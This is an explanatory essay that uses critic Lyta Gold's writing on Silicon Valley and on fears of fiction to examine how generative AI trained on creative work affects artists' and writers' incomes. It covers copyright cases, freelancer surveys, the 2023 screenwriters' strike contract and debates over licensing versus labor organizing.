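# Lyta Gold on generative AI and the work of writers and artists

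## Lyta Gold's views on technology, art and power

Lyta Gold is a left-wing American essayist, fiction writer and critic. In 2020 she was managing editor of *Current Affairs*, a left-wing magazine of politics and culture that Oren Nimni and Nathan J. Robinson founded in 2015. The Real News Network's *Author Archives* list her as a freelance writer and editor and as host of the network's podcast *Art for the End Times*. According to her author page at Jewish Currents, she lives in Massachusetts and has written for publications including *The New York Times* and *The Baffler*. The leftist magazine *Protean* has published her essays and fiction. She also publishes a newsletter, *Lyta's List*. Her book *Dangerous Fictions*, about the fear that fiction corrupts its readers, came out in October 2024.

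Generative AI may upset Gold's trade, among others. It is software that produces text, images, sound or video after learning patterns from existing examples, called training data. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers until the output resembles the examples, which takes a very large number of them. Companies gather much of this data by scraping, the automatic copying of material from websites in bulk, often without asking the people who made it. Fortune (2024) reported in October on artists' copyright suits against AI companies, and on an open letter against training models on creative works that more than 15,000 visual artists, writers, musicians and others had signed.

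Gold has said little directly about generative AI. Readers must infer most of her position from her lengthy writing about the people who finance new technology and about how the public overrates the danger of art. Two old terms of the left make her views easier to follow. Capital means the people who own businesses and machines, and labor means the people who live by selling their work to them.

### *The Fake Nerd Boys of Silicon Valley*

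In *The Fake Nerd Boys of Silicon Valley* (July 2020), Gold asked why the future had turned out so disappointing. She began with Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded the surveillance and data company Palantir, because he had made the same complaint. Thiel told *The New Yorker* in 2011 that science fiction had collapsed. He said that around 1970 it was about walking on the moon with a robot friend, and by 2008 it was about technology that failed or did harm. Gold, who was living in Queens during the first wave of the coronavirus, did not dispute that the times were bleak, but she disagreed with Thiel about who was to blame.

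Gold wrote that the technology billionaires had responded to the disappointment with plans to escape. Thiel favored private countries at sea, Jeff Bezos of Amazon wanted colonies on the Moon or in orbit, and Elon Musk wanted them on Mars. Gold doubted that any of these plans would work, and cited a 2018 NASA report on how far off the technology for settling Mars still was. Her more serious objection was about the workers. She quoted the journalist Keith A. Spencer, who had imagined a housekeeper at a Martian resort whose employer controls her food, messages and oxygen, with no government to complain to.

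Gold also gave the example of Blue Origin, Bezos's rocket company, which kept operating through the stay-at-home orders because it held government contracts. The company planned to launch New Shepard, a rocket designed to give wealthy passengers a few minutes of weightlessness, from Texas on April 10, 2020. Workers in Washington State worried that they might carry the virus into a rural area with few resources. Executives threatened to fire workers who voiced concerns, and one executive, Jeff Ashby, reportedly told employees to ask themselves whether they were "acting as a toxin in the organization." Gold replied that the senior leadership was the toxin.

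The Blue Origin case is the firmest evidence in the essay because it concerns what managers did rather than what billionaires dream about, though Gold took it from press reports on one company in one emergency. Nobody at Blue Origin lost work to a machine, so the case supports the narrower claim that the owners of an advanced technology can make workers bear its risks while others benefit.

Gold linked the gap between technology's grand promises and its shabby results to a failure of reading. A journalist had praised Musk's plans by recalling the opening of a Philip K. Dick story in which a man wakes up wanting to go to Mars. Gold noted that the man is a miserable employee who cannot afford the trip and goes to buy a false memory of it. Thiel likes *Star Wars* because he considers it the capitalist film, with a plot driven by the smuggler Han Solo's debt. Gold pointed out that the debt is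 a side matter and that the creditor is strangled by his own slave. Palantir takes its name from the seeing-stones in *The Lord of the Rings*, which leave almost anyone who uses them in the enemy's power. Thiel had defended the company by arguing that good surveillance tools would spare the country harsher measures. Gold compared this argument to the speech in which the wizard Saruman proposes to join the winning side and guide it from within.

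The literary argument is entertaining and takes up much of the essay, but Gold conceded late in the essay that bad reading is not the root of the trouble. The root is that men like Thiel have the capital to build what they have misunderstood. Even with perfect taste in fantasy novels, Thiel would have the same money and employees. The literary argument therefore explains the style of these men's projects better than the projects' effects on their employees.

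Gold inferred what the billionaires would build if they could from another of their favorite books, Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged*. In the novel, an elite withdraws to a refuge called Galt's Gulch. Gold observed that the refuge lives on capital produced by other people's labor, while those people remain outside in a collapsing society. (In an attempt to found a real Galt's Gulch in Chile, buyers paid thousands of dollars for land that was not for sale.) She guessed that Silicon Valley would turn to neo-feudalism next, and pointed to Curtis Yarvin, an anti-democratic blogger whose ventures Thiel had invested in.

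Gold took her account of Thiel's own version from George Packer, the journalist who wrote the 2011 profile. Packer pictured a techno-utopia in which a few thousand Americans might own robot-driven cars and live to 150, while millions lose their jobs to computers much smarter than they are and die at sixty. The passage bears more directly on AI than anything else in the essay, but it is Packer's interpretation of Thiel's outlook. Thiel had announced no such plan, and neither Packer nor Gold forecast how many jobs would be lost or in which trades. Gold used the picture to show whom such a future would serve.

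Defenders of capitalism such as the psychologist Steven Pinker argue that capitalism and development keep making the world better. Gold called indicators such as access to cell phones and clean water cherry-picked, and thought the pandemic had shown how badly the system handles a crisis. She gave no indicators of her own, so her objection does not settle the matter for people who consider clean water a good measure of progress.

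Gold's most sweeping claim about technology is that under capitalism new hardware and software have only two real purposes, to collect data and to sell it. She was thinking of doorbell cameras and the software employers use to watch their staff, and she borrowed the writer Nicole Aschoff's phrase "capital's fantasy" for a future in which people's movements and rhythms fit the needs of profit. Taken literally, the claim is contradicted by Gold's own examples. The New Shepard rocket was built to sell rides, and the Juicero, a $400 device she mocked, was built to squeeze packets of juice. A looser version, that investors fund whatever brings them a return, is easier to defend. An argument about AI would also need this version, since it implies that a company will use a writing machine to cut its wage bill if that is profitable, whatever the engineers hoped for. Gold also complained that Silicon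 Valley's products were objects taken from earlier works. Her targets included an umbrella whose handle glows before rain, though the complaint may remind a reader today of the charge against image generators.

In the second half of the essay, Gold describes a better future, offering a principle more than a program. She wrote that utopia means something only if it is for everyone. She argued that wonder and the ability to imagine another world are worth keeping, disagreeing with Packer, who thought Thiel's circle had never outgrown a youthful wonder. She also distrusted all talk of the inevitable, reasoning that if resistance to a technology really were futile, its promoters would have no reason to keep telling people so. Her example is Tolkien's Denethor, who sees in a seeing-stone that his city is on fire and kills himself because he believes everything is lost, although the city survives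 the fire.

Gold's two favorite kinds of story differ on what to do with a powerful machine. In *Star Trek*, a device makes whatever anyone needs, and money has disappeared. In *The Lord of the Rings*, the heroes destroy the Ring because anyone who kept it to overthrow the tyrant would take the tyrant's place. A follower of the first story might want generative AI under common ownership, while a follower of the second would want to be rid of it. Gold did not choose between them or discuss the contracts, wages or laws that might govern such a machine in the meantime.

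### *Dangerous Fictions* and the alarm over AI art

Gold's book, which began as an idea for an article, is about the power that people attribute to art. She told Publishers Weekly (2024) that when book bans picked up in the United States in 2021, she noticed how closely the new fear of fiction resembled other popular beliefs about the power of art, which had been driving her crazy for about a decade.

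Soft Skull Press describes the thesis of *Dangerous Fictions* as the claim that a panic about art is largely a panic about power in disguise. In Gold's account, people who attack a novel say they fear its effect on readers, but they want to control who those readers become. The readers they worry about are nearly always other people, very often women or children. Fighting over a book is also a convenient substitute for fights over money and access, which are harder to win.

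According to a 2024 review in The Rumpus, Gold's book begins its history of fears about fiction with Plato, who wanted to ban poets from his ideal society, and moves on to the moralists who thought early novels were ruining the young women who enjoyed them. Comic books, pulp novels, video games and superhero films drew similar fears. The present-day example is Florida, where, according to BUST's *Fiction, Fear, and Fascism*, some parents who fear books are indifferent to school shootings.

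Gold is just as critical of people who expect fiction to do good. In a line that BUST quotes, she writes that reading the right novel gives "the semblance of having done some kind of interior political work" but leaves material conditions unchanged. Bader, reviewing the book for *NewPages*, highlighted her point that however frightening climate fiction is, people still have to dismantle the fossil fuel infrastructure and build something else.

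The book's account of the CIA funding writers in the middle of the twentieth century is hard to reconcile with this view. Those writers' books promoted individualism, self-reliance and capitalism, and the reviewer for The Rumpus concluded that Americans still live in the country this propaganda created. If that is right, fiction had a large effect. The two positions are consistent only if a story has little force by itself and much more when a rich institution pays for it and spreads it. That would bring the book close to the 2020 essay, in which the capital behind a fantasy mattered more than the fantasy.

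Neither Soft Skull's description of *Dangerous Fictions* nor Gold's interviews with BUST and Publishers Weekly mentions AI. Readers are left to decide whether her thesis counts against the alarm over AI art, and the answer is not obvious. Some of that alarm does look like the older panics. Jacobin's *AI Art Is Weird, Sad, and Ugly. Let’s Not Pretend Otherwise* (2025) has a title that a Victorian could have used against cheap novels with one word changed. A skeptic drawing on Gold's book might add that arguing about whether a picture has a soul lets people avoid the question of who gets paid.

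The skeptic's argument has two problems. First, the Jacobin article openly blames capitalism in its opening lines, for putting profit ahead of people's own interests and so cutting them off from the creative act. Second, and more importantly, the panics in Gold's history were about what a work does to its audience, while the artists in Fortune's report were complaining about what AI companies do to the people who make the work, by training on it without consent and lowering its value. On Gold's theory, a panic about art distracts people from concerns like money. Her thesis therefore counts against the complaint that AI pictures are ugly or will coarsen the public, but not against the complaint about pay and permission.

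Gold told BUST that some features of the world need to change so that everyone can be equal, happy and safe, while others merely make an onlooker uncomfortable. Her example of the second kind was people's taste for romance novels about shapeshifting dragons, which may be nobody else's business. By that standard, a person who enjoys generated pictures at home is doing nothing wrong, but a publisher that drops its illustrators should have to justify it. The distinction is harder to apply to generated art than to dragon romances, because customers who are privately content with generated covers may make it safe for the publisher to stop paying for drawn ones.

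### "Publishing is a fake industry"

Gold worked in publishing and had a low opinion of it. In 2024, when the first box of copies of *Dangerous Fictions* reached her, she wrote a newsletter post titled "publishing is a fake industry." Reletter's directory entry for the newsletter, *Lyta's List*, reproduces the opening, in which she finds it hard to be excited about the box amid a run of personal and family crises. In her next message, she described the post as a condemnation of the publishing industry. She doubted that it was groundbreaking, but said that readers had responded strongly and that many new subscribers had joined after it.

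Gold also criticized readers. In a passage of the book that BUST raised with her, she wrote that people tend to picture the writer as a woman and still hold women responsible for everyone else's feelings and moral hygiene. When BUST asked how this could change, she said it starts with understanding that there are proper ways to criticize an upsetting book, and that tagging the author on social media to demand amends is not one of them.

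If writers were already doing badly in publishing, then AI did not cause all of their present trouble, and removing it would not provide a comfortable living to the many who never had one. But people with little bargaining power are also the easiest to replace or pay less when a cheaper method appears, so their weak position makes the threat from AI more serious.

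## How AI trained on artists' work could cost them work

The argument that generative AI will impoverish artists has five steps. Companies copy works without asking or paying. They train a model on the copies. The model's output competes with the people who made the originals. Employers then commission less from those people or pay them less, and the savings go to the owners of the businesses and the machines. Gold has argued only for the last step, in her 2020 essay on Silicon Valley, which discussed rockets and surveillance rather than generative AI. Artists, journalists and scholars have argued for the other four.

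In a passage from *Dangerous Fictions* quoted by a Goodreads reader, Gold writes that creative people keep creating "even though it doesn't pay enough to live." As Bader summarizes the book, market forces heavily control novels, films and games even in politically quiet times. Artists who will keep working anyway are in a poor position to refuse a pay cut. The Goodreads reader, who writes fiction, added her own lament that AI was coming for most creators.

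### Copying and learning

According to Bot Populi's *Poetry is not a luxury*, illustrators who had posted pictures on ArtStation and Instagram began to recognize their work in AI-generated images. One source of training data was LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion image links with captions. A company that uses the list downloads the images and trains a model to connect pictures with words. Writers were in the same position. Brooklyn Eagle's *Fiction writers fear the rise of AI* (2023) reported that more than 10,000 of them endorsed an open letter that summer from the Authors Guild, an American writers' association, asking AI companies not to use copyrighted work without permission or compensation.

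The artist Molly Crabapple was harsher in a statement quoted by the design magazine Eye (2023). She wrote that all the major image generators "are trained on stolen images" and that their purpose is to deskill, disempower and replace artists. The writer in Eye thought this hyperbolic and was more struck by how good Midjourney's compositions were. Crabapple's claim about purpose is much harder to prove than her claim about training, but the artists' argument doesn't need the claim about purpose, because their incomes depend on how employers use the tools.

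Some people answer the charge of theft by saying that human artists also learn from other people's work. Pursuit's *Human remixes pay creatives, AI just pays shareholders* accepts part of this. A model breaks its training data into small units called tokens and learns to predict which tokens should follow a prompt. The article compares this process to remixing a song or writing an academic essay, and notes that fan fiction writers have reworked other people's stories for decades. In AWP's *Scraping the Writer*, a novelist whose books were scraped is glad when people learn from them, and offers free talks and mentoring to help, but calls generative AI a "plagiarism blender."

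Theft is a poor word for training AI on artists' work, because novelists still have their books and nobody owns a style. But a student who learns from an illustrator becomes one more illustrator, who works at human speed and has to charge enough to live on, while a model can fill thousands of orders at once for very little money. Even if the comparison with human learning describes training well, it is almost no guide to what happens to artists' incomes.

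### What the courts have decided

In 2026 the law newsletter *ChatGPT Is Eating the World* counted 130 copyright suits worldwide against AI companies. In the best known, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, William Alsup, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled in June 2025 that training a model on books was fair use, the American exception that permits some copying without the owner's consent. He also ruled that the exception did not cover the library of pirated books that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had downloaded and kept. That September Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books before lawyers' fees.

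The money compensates authors and publishers for the pirated copies. Under Alsup's reasoning, a company that buys one copy of each book, scans it and trains on the scan owes the author nothing more.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Vince Chhabria, another judge in the same court, decided *Kadrey v. Meta* in Meta's favor for a different reason. He thought a model could harm authors by flooding the market with competing books, and that this harm could defeat a fair use defense, but he found that the plaintiffs had presented too little evidence of it. His opinion makes the third step of the artists' argument a legal question as well as an economic one.

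In January 2023 the visual artists Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued several companies, including Stability AI and Midjourney, which make image generators. In August 2024 Judge William Orrick ruled that their main copyright claims were plausible enough to proceed, including the theory that the model itself contains copies of their pictures. He did not decide the question of fair use.

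Britain's High Court sided with Stability AI in an infringement claim by the photo agency Getty Images, according to headlines from the newsletter *Charting Gen AI* listed on Reletter. During the trial, Getty had dropped its claim about the training because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. After the judgment, it asked for stronger transparency rules.

### Generated work on the market

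Some authors have already found AI-generated books on sale beside their own. Paste's *Generative AI is Turning Publishing Into a Swamp of Slop* describes one who saw "A Summary Of Latinoland" listed right below the real *LatinoLand*. It also reports that Amazon customers could buy a $4.99 summary of a book by the journalist Joseph Cox. Such titles can appear within 24 hours of a book's release. In *What AI Can’t Steal from You*, Jane Friedman describes how someone used AI to write half a dozen books and published them under her name.

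These sellers behaved badly, but the cases are weak evidence for the argument about training. None of the accounts includes a figure for lost sales. The sellers also didn't need a model trained on their victims' books, since anyone can paste a new book into a chatbot and ask for a summary. Similarly, in illustration, a company could license every picture it trains on and still sell a model that draws passable covers. Paying for training data would correct the wrong of using people's work without payment, but writers and artists would still face much the same competition.

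AI-generated pictures have also appeared in *The New Yorker*, one of the most prestigious places to publish illustration. In April 2026 the magazine ran a profile of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, with a picture in which copies of his face hover around his head. The credit named the artist, David Szauder, and disclosed that he had used AI. Virginia (2026), in *Your article about AI doesn't need AI art*, suggested that this disclosure might scare illustrators far more than the faces. The work still went to a named artist, but an artist who doesn't use AI might otherwise have had it.

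Defenders of the technology answer that cheap tools let more people create. *Generative AI and Creative Work* (2025), a review of online media, found claims throughout the coverage that automation separates an idea from the labor of carrying it out, and that creativity becomes democratic once skill matters less. The researchers distrusted this story and thought it served to assert power over the creative economy. Some working artists nevertheless confirm part of it. In The Yale Review's *How LLMs Set My Fiction Free*, a novelist with seven published books recalls a draft that went wrong in 2017 and says AI made writing fun again. Techdirt's *Is AI Art The End For Artists?* answers no and introduces the designer Rob Sheridan, who has embraced the tools. Scientific American's *The Slop Cycle* argues that every new medium produces a flood of rubbish, that audiences adapt to it, and that some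 of it turns into art.

Even if all of this is true, illustrators could still go broke. Petre and Ticona, two scholars of media and labor, point out that more people have always wanted to write, paint and act than there were paying jobs, which is why most artists earn little from the work they like best. A tool that lets millions more people make decent pictures benefits those people, but it also adds to the supply and pushes down the price.

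### Fewer commissions and smaller fees

Most illustrators work by the job, so publishers and magazines can order less work from them and seldom have to fire anyone. Suppose a publisher buys 20 covers a year at $1,000 each. It then starts using an image generator for 15 of them and pays illustrators $200 per cover to fix the hands and lettering. It still commissions the other 5 at the old price. The illustrators' income from this publisher falls from $20,000 to $8,000, although they still work on every cover.

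A count of the covers that people worked on would show no displacement, even if illustrators were correcting generated pictures instead of painting their own. The effect on each illustrator depends on how long a correction takes. For example, an illustrator who earned $25 an hour for a painted cover that took 40 hours might now be paid $200 to correct a generated one. If the correction takes 8 hours, the hourly rate is the same, but the illustrator has to find other work to fill the remaining time. If it takes 20 hours, because generated pictures go wrong in ways that are tedious to repair, the rate drops to $10 and the illustrator is deskilled, doing duller work for less money.

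Economists sometimes hope that a cheaper product will sell so much better that workers earn as much as before. Here the publisher would have to order 60 more corrected covers to make up the missing $12,000, which would mean publishing 80 books a year instead of 20.

Creative jobs are an attractive target for cuts. *Artists are losing work, wages, and hope* reports that business customers soon found AI output too unreliable for jobs that demand accuracy, and turned to creative jobs instead. An odd shadow on a book cover may not cause the trouble that a wrong figure in an invoice does. For a publisher, AI-generated text is riskier than cover art. Kill Your Darlings' *Writing in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists Hachette's decision to pull the novel *Shy Girl* among several recent literary controversies over AI, and finds even the biggest publishers woefully unprepared.

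People in the illustration trade disagree about whose jobs AI threatens. In *The Human Touch*, an episode of the podcast Imaginary Worlds, the artist Steven Zapata calls image generators an existential threat, especially to freelance fantasy illustrators. Lauren Panepinto, the creative director of Orbit Books, did not think they would put her or the artists she works with out of work yet. A freelance illustrator at Muddy Colors, who has also been an art director, argues that clients now reward memorable work with a distinct voice, and that using AI makes an artist less employable.

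If that is right, established artists may be fairly safe, and the losses will fall on people who have not had time to develop a voice. Ortiz, one of the artists suing Stability AI, grew up in a lower-middle-class family in Puerto Rico. She told Petre and Ticona that she could not have lived as an artist without the kind of starter jobs that many people today cannot find. They meant tasks like coloring comics, taking notes for television writers and reading a publisher's unsolicited manuscripts. An interviewee in the Los Angeles Times (2023) said that many writers support their literary work through commercial writing and editing, and that some of those jobs might disappear. A novelist could therefore lose her living to AI even if no reader chose a generated novel over hers.

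### The evidence on lost work

*Precarity and Solidarity* (2024), one of the more detailed surveys of fiction writers, shows how hard it is to separate what has happened from what people fear. Lamb, Brown and Grossman questioned 137 writers in May 2024 and counted as professional anyone who had ever been paid for a piece of prose fiction. They recruited through writers' online groups and the social media account of Lamb, who is queer and disabled. In the resulting sample, 63% identified as LGBTQ+ and 62% as disabled or neurodivergent, compared with 12% and 11% in the Authors Guild survey they used for comparison. After dropping 8 writers who had answered too few questions, they split the rest into 54 who were both queer and disabled and 75 others.

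| Share who said making money had become, or would become, harder | Queer and disabled writers | Other writers |
|---|---|---|
| For themselves, past five years | 31% | 38% |
| For all writers, past five years | 51% | 57% |
| For themselves, next five years | 42% | 47% |
| For all writers, next five years | 75% | 64% |

Both the queer and disabled writers and the other writers were more pessimistic about the future than about the past, and more pessimistic about other writers than about themselves. Some of the pessimism about "all writers" probably comes from reading about AI rather than from experience. The two groups' answers about their own earnings differed by no more than chance would explain, but 72% of the queer and disabled writers called AI's effects very negative, compared with 52% of the others.

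Lamb and colleagues also asked how much of the change in the industry AI had caused. Among the queer and disabled writers, nobody answered "entirely," 13% answered "mostly" and 58% "somewhat." Their answers were moderate, even though they intensely dislike the technology. Their low incomes suggest why they are so vulnerable. The median writer in the whole sample earned $1,500 from fiction, compared with $695.50 for the median queer and disabled writer. The survey recorded each writer's income only once, so it cannot show whether AI had lowered it.

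Other surveys asked directly about losses. The Society of Authors, a British union, heard from about 800 members in January 2024. Among illustrators, 26% said that they had already lost work to generative AI and 37% that it had reduced the value of their income; among translators, the figures were 36% and 43%. In a University of Cambridge report of November 2025, 39% of 258 published novelists said that AI had already hurt their income, while 85% expected it to do so. Reports of past losses are stronger evidence than forecasts. But members who had lost work had more reason to answer, and freelancers often have to guess why a client stopped hiring them.

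Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou used records from Upwork to compare freelancers whose work ChatGPT could do, such as writing and editing, with freelancers whose work it could not. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, the exposed group's monthly jobs fell by about 2% and their monthly earnings by about 5% relative to the rest. A general slump would have hit both groups, so the difference is a fair estimate of AI's effect. Freelancers with excellent track records did no better than others, which counts against the idea that doing high-quality work protects freelancers from AI.

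Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu counted job posts on a large freelance platform and found a bigger drop. Relative to posts for jobs that depend on manual skills, posts for writing and coding fell by 21% after ChatGPT appeared, and posts for image creation fell by 17% after the image generators did. Fewer posts don't necessarily mean lower income, and neither team studied novelists or cover artists, whose clients care more about who does the work. Both teams also measured the effects of early systems, which were much weaker than today's. The losses are measurable in cheap, anonymous commercial work, which has often paid artists' rent.

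### Who gets the savings

Many writers were in trouble before generative AI. Truthdig's *Large Language Muddle* lists falling web traffic and stagnant book sales among the problems freelancers already had when ChatGPT arrived. The Los Angeles Times interviewee said high rents also make it impossible to live on almost nothing while finishing a book. McAvan (2023) argues in *Make it new?* that AI art intensifies existing tendencies of platform capitalism rather than creating new ones.

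This leads easily to the view that capitalism harms art more than AI does. Gold's writing gives that view a good deal of support, as does the work of Cory Doctorow, a novelist and critic of the technology industry who has applied a similar analysis to AI. According to *Who serves whom?*, a review from the Institute of Current World Affairs, Doctorow sees the real threat in executives' old motives, such as slashing costs and weakening organized labor. In *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, Pennisi reports that Doctorow judges a technology less by what it does than by whom it does it for and whom it does it to.

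Blaming capitalism is a weak defense of AI. A publisher that had always wanted cheaper covers could not get them for $200 until a machine did most of the drawing, so the desire to cut costs and the machine both caused the illustrators' loss.

Owners are less certain to keep the gain than Gold's account of Silicon Valley would suggest. The hypothetical publisher saves $12,000 a year, minus the price of the software. It could pay that to its shareholders, but if its rivals have the same software, competition may force it to lower its book prices, passing some of the savings to readers. The illustrators get none of the money unless they have the bargaining power to demand a share.

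## The 2023 writers' strike and the proposed remedies

In 2023, American screenwriters used bargaining power that illustrators lack. About 11,500 film and television writers went on strike on May 2 and stayed out for 148 days. They belong to the Writers Guild of America (WGA), two allied unions that bargain jointly with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which represents the studios and streaming companies. Their contract, the Minimum Basic Agreement, sets minimum pay and conditions for screenwriters.

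Streaming pay and shrinking writing staffs were at least as important to the strikers as AI. Jacobin's *Hollywood Is on Strike Against High-Tech Exploitation* (2023) treated these issues as a single question of whether average entertainment workers would still earn a living in a rich industry or executives would use technology such as AI to take all the money.

Gold's own views on the strike are hard to find. Her essay on Silicon Valley came out three years before it, and her interview with BUST did not touch on writers' pay. In a 2024 issue of her newsletter, listed by Reletter, she wrote about Maureen Ryan's *Burn It Down*, a book on abuses of power in Hollywood, and called its subject infuriating. That does not amount to endorsing particular contract terms. The proposed remedies come from unions, publishers, governments and other critics on the left.

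### From the first demand to the contract

The WGA published its demands on the eve of the strike. It wanted rules that AI could not write or rewrite scripts, that AI output could not serve as source material (the industry's term for a novel or article that a script adapts), and that companies could not train AI on its members' scripts. The AMPTP rejected all of this and offered annual meetings about advances in technology. It argued that writers wanted to use AI themselves, and that the technology raised hard questions about credit and copyright.

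By August, the studios had changed their position considerably and offered to guarantee that generated text would not reduce a writer's pay or credit. The two sides reached a deal in late September, and 99% of the union members who voted approved it. Fortune published *Humans win the first big AI labor dispute* (Meyer, 2023) on the day the strike ended. The headline describes the deal's rules on pay and credit more accurately than its rules on training.

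The contract relies mainly on its definition of "literary material", which covers the scripts, outlines and treatments that earn a writer money and credit. The two sides agreed that a generative AI system's output is not literary material because the system is not a person. A studio therefore cannot list a chatbot as a film's first writer and treat the human as someone who came in later to help.

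A company may not require a writer to use AI software. A writer may choose to use it, but only with the company's consent and under its policies. The company may refuse, for instance because it fears losing the copyright. The U.S. Copyright Office does not register text that a machine produced without a human author, so studios have their own reason to keep people writing. The ban on requiring AI is probably weaker in practice than on paper, because a writer who hopes to be hired again may find it hard to turn down a suggestion to use it, especially if the company set the deadline on the assumption that she would.

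Companies must also tell a writer when written material they provide was generated by AI or includes AI output. This rule depends on the companies' honesty. An executive who reads a chatbot's outline and passes on the ideas in conversation has not provided any written material, and the writer may never find out.

The two sides postponed their dispute over using WGA members' scripts to train AI. They acknowledged that the law was unsettled and reserved their rights, including the WGA's right to argue that such training is unlawful or breaks the contract. The studios did not promise to stop the practice or pay for it, but they agreed to meet the union at least twice a year to discuss their use of AI.

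### A writer gets a generated draft

Suppose a studio has a chatbot produce a screenplay and hires a writer to fix it. Suppose also that the minimum fee is $100,000 for an original screenplay and $35,000 for a rewrite. Without the AI clauses, the studio could call the job a rewrite and save $65,000. It could also treat the generated draft as source material, which would weaken the writer's claim to a "written by" credit. She might also lose her separated rights, which the union won for writers of original stories, such as the right to publish the script and to receive payments for sequels.

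Under the 2023 contract, the studio must tell the writer that the draft is AI-generated and pay her at least $100,000, as if she had started from nothing. The draft cannot count against her when the union decides the credits, or make her lose the separated rights. If someone else later rewrites her script, the two may have to share credit, as on any film.

The clauses directly address deskilling, because the studio cannot lower the minimum fee by generating a draft first. But many established writers earn well above the minimum. If this writer normally charges $300,000, the clauses do not prevent the studio from offering her $150,000 by arguing that much of the work is already done. The clauses also apply only to generated material that nobody has published or otherwise exploited before, so a studio that bought the rights to a published AI-generated novel might still be able to treat it as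 source material.

Under a similar rule for book covers, the hypothetical publisher that paid illustrators $200 to correct a generated cover would have to pay the full $1,000. A rule about fees protects illustrators who are hired, but it cannot make a publisher hire them. With little reason to commission corrections at that price, the publisher might go back to ordering painted covers, or it might print the generated ones with their flaws and pay no illustrator.

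### The limits of the contract

The 2023 agreement did address jobs in one way, by setting minimum staffs for many television series. A season of seven to twelve episodes, for example, generally needs at least five writers unless one person writes all of it. But no clause obliges a studio to make the series. The WGA's western branch counted 1,819 television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season, 42% fewer than in the season before. The strike and the end of the streaming boom explain much of the fall, and AI may have played no part. Still, employment can drop this far under a contract that most people regarded as a victory.

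The gap on training became important in November 2024, when *The Atlantic* reported that technology companies had trained models on subtitles from more than 53,000 films and 85,000 television episodes. The WGA responded by urging the studios to sue, because studios usually own the copyright in the scripts they commission. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025. In December 2025, however, Disney announced a deal that would let people make videos of its characters with OpenAI's software, and the WGA protested that this rewarded a company that had taken its members' work. As the copyright owner, a studio can choose whether to sue an AI company or make a deal with it, and writers share in the proceeds only if their contract gives them a share.

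The 2023 agreement expired on May 1, 2026. The two sides had reached a new deal that April without another strike, and it runs for four years instead of the usual three. The union's health plan was running short of money and was a central issue in the talks. Protections that a union wins by bargaining last only as long as the contract, so it has to defend them in each round alongside its members' other needs.

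Other unions have gone further and tried to protect the jobs themselves. In April 2026, staff at ProPublica, a nonprofit investigative newsroom, walked out for 24 hours after managers refused to rule out layoffs related to AI. They were the first journalists to strike over AI provisions, according to *The Journalists Striking Over AI* (Muldowney, 2026). Their demand addresses job losses, which the screenwriters' rules on credit and pay mostly don't cover. It is also harder to win, because an employer gives up more by promising not to lay staff off than by promising to pay them properly.

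Novelists and freelance illustrators cannot simply copy either union. American labor law protects collective bargaining by employees, but antitrust law generally treats agreements on prices among independent contractors as price-fixing. Screenwriters count as employees partly because they long ago agreed to let studios own the copyright in exchange for being able to bargain together over pay. A novelist keeps her copyright but negotiates with her publisher alone. Governments could change this. In 2022 the European Commission published guidelines under which self-employed people who work alone can bargain collectively in many situations without breaking competition law.

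### Consent and licensing

People who own their work can demand payment for its use. Licensing is meant to provide both the permission and the compensation that the Authors Guild's open letter asked for.

HarperCollins, one of the five biggest American publishers, has tried paying authors to license their books to an AI company. 404 Media reported that authors could opt in to the deal, and that HarperCollins did not name the buyer. The offer, which came to light in November 2024, covered selected older nonfiction titles and paid the author $2,500 per book for a three-year license. That is about $833 a year, more than half of what the median writer in the survey by Lamb and colleagues earned from fiction. But the payment goes to authors who already have a suitable book on a big publisher's list, so it doesn't help a beginner who has lost the commercial work that paid her rent and has no book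 to license.

The Taper's *Publishers Weekly* (2023), a post on a copyright blog at the University of Virginia, argued that copyright could not save the parts of the creative economy that AI might decimate fastest. Its author thought the actors' and writers' strikes, which sought a sustainable way to live with the technology, were more relevant. That is true of income from new commissions, but licensing can still give authors some money and the power to refuse use of their work, a power many want for its own sake.

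### Labor or property

Some writers on the left think artists should not ask for licenses. James Parker and Jake Goldenfein use the music industry as their example. Universal, Sony and Warner, which control about 70% of the global music market, sued the song generators Suno and Udio in 2024 for copying recordings to train their models. Many musicians cheered the labels on. In *Labor not property*, Parker and Goldenfein (2025) argue that these musicians were backing the wrong side in a dispute between two sets of owners.

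Much of their argument is about how to divide the money. If fees were based on the number of recordings, Joy Division, with its handful of albums, would earn less than its many imitators. If they were based on streams, the ten most-streamed artists would collect about 36% of the total. Paying artists whenever a user asks for their style would leave out the earlier musicians they learned it from. Labels and platforms would negotiate on the artists' behalf, and musicians might have to agree to AI training to get a record deal.

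The sums at stake for most musicians are also small. According to Parker and Goldenfein, most full-time musicians in Australia earn between $6,000 and $15,000 a year, and only 15% of that comes from streaming. That works out at $900 to $2,250. Even a license that doubled their streaming income would leave them poor. Parker and Goldenfein doubt it would pay that much, because a company that had to match ordinary royalties would have little reason to generate music.

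They correctly expected the labels and the AI companies to settle soon. Universal settled with Udio about a month after the essay appeared, and Warner settled with both Udio and Suno in November 2025. The settlements came with plans for licensed products. HarperCollins partly contradicts their pessimism about consent, since it let authors decide book by book. But those authors had already signed their contracts, and a publisher can put AI terms into the next contract before the author has any leverage.

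Parker and Goldenfein's most ambitious claim is weaker. They argue that musicians who can charge for training will in effect own the building blocks of music, such as genre and rhythm, which copyright has always left free. But a rule against copying recordings without permission would not stop anyone from playing the blues, and an AI company could hire musicians to record new blues songs and train on those. The rule would make some ways of learning a style more expensive, which matters, particularly for small developers and researchers, but it would not give musicians anything close to ownership of the style.

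Clarissou (2023), in *Artisanal Intelligence*, reaches a similar view of copyright from Marxist theory and is much ruder about artists. Clarissou sorts their complaints into a belief in the special human soul of the artist, a claim that training steals their property, and a fear of losing clients, and accepts only the last as legitimate. Clarissou argues that many artists think like small business owners, even when they depend on big clients as much as any employee does, and so ask for stronger property rights when they should be organizing with other workers.

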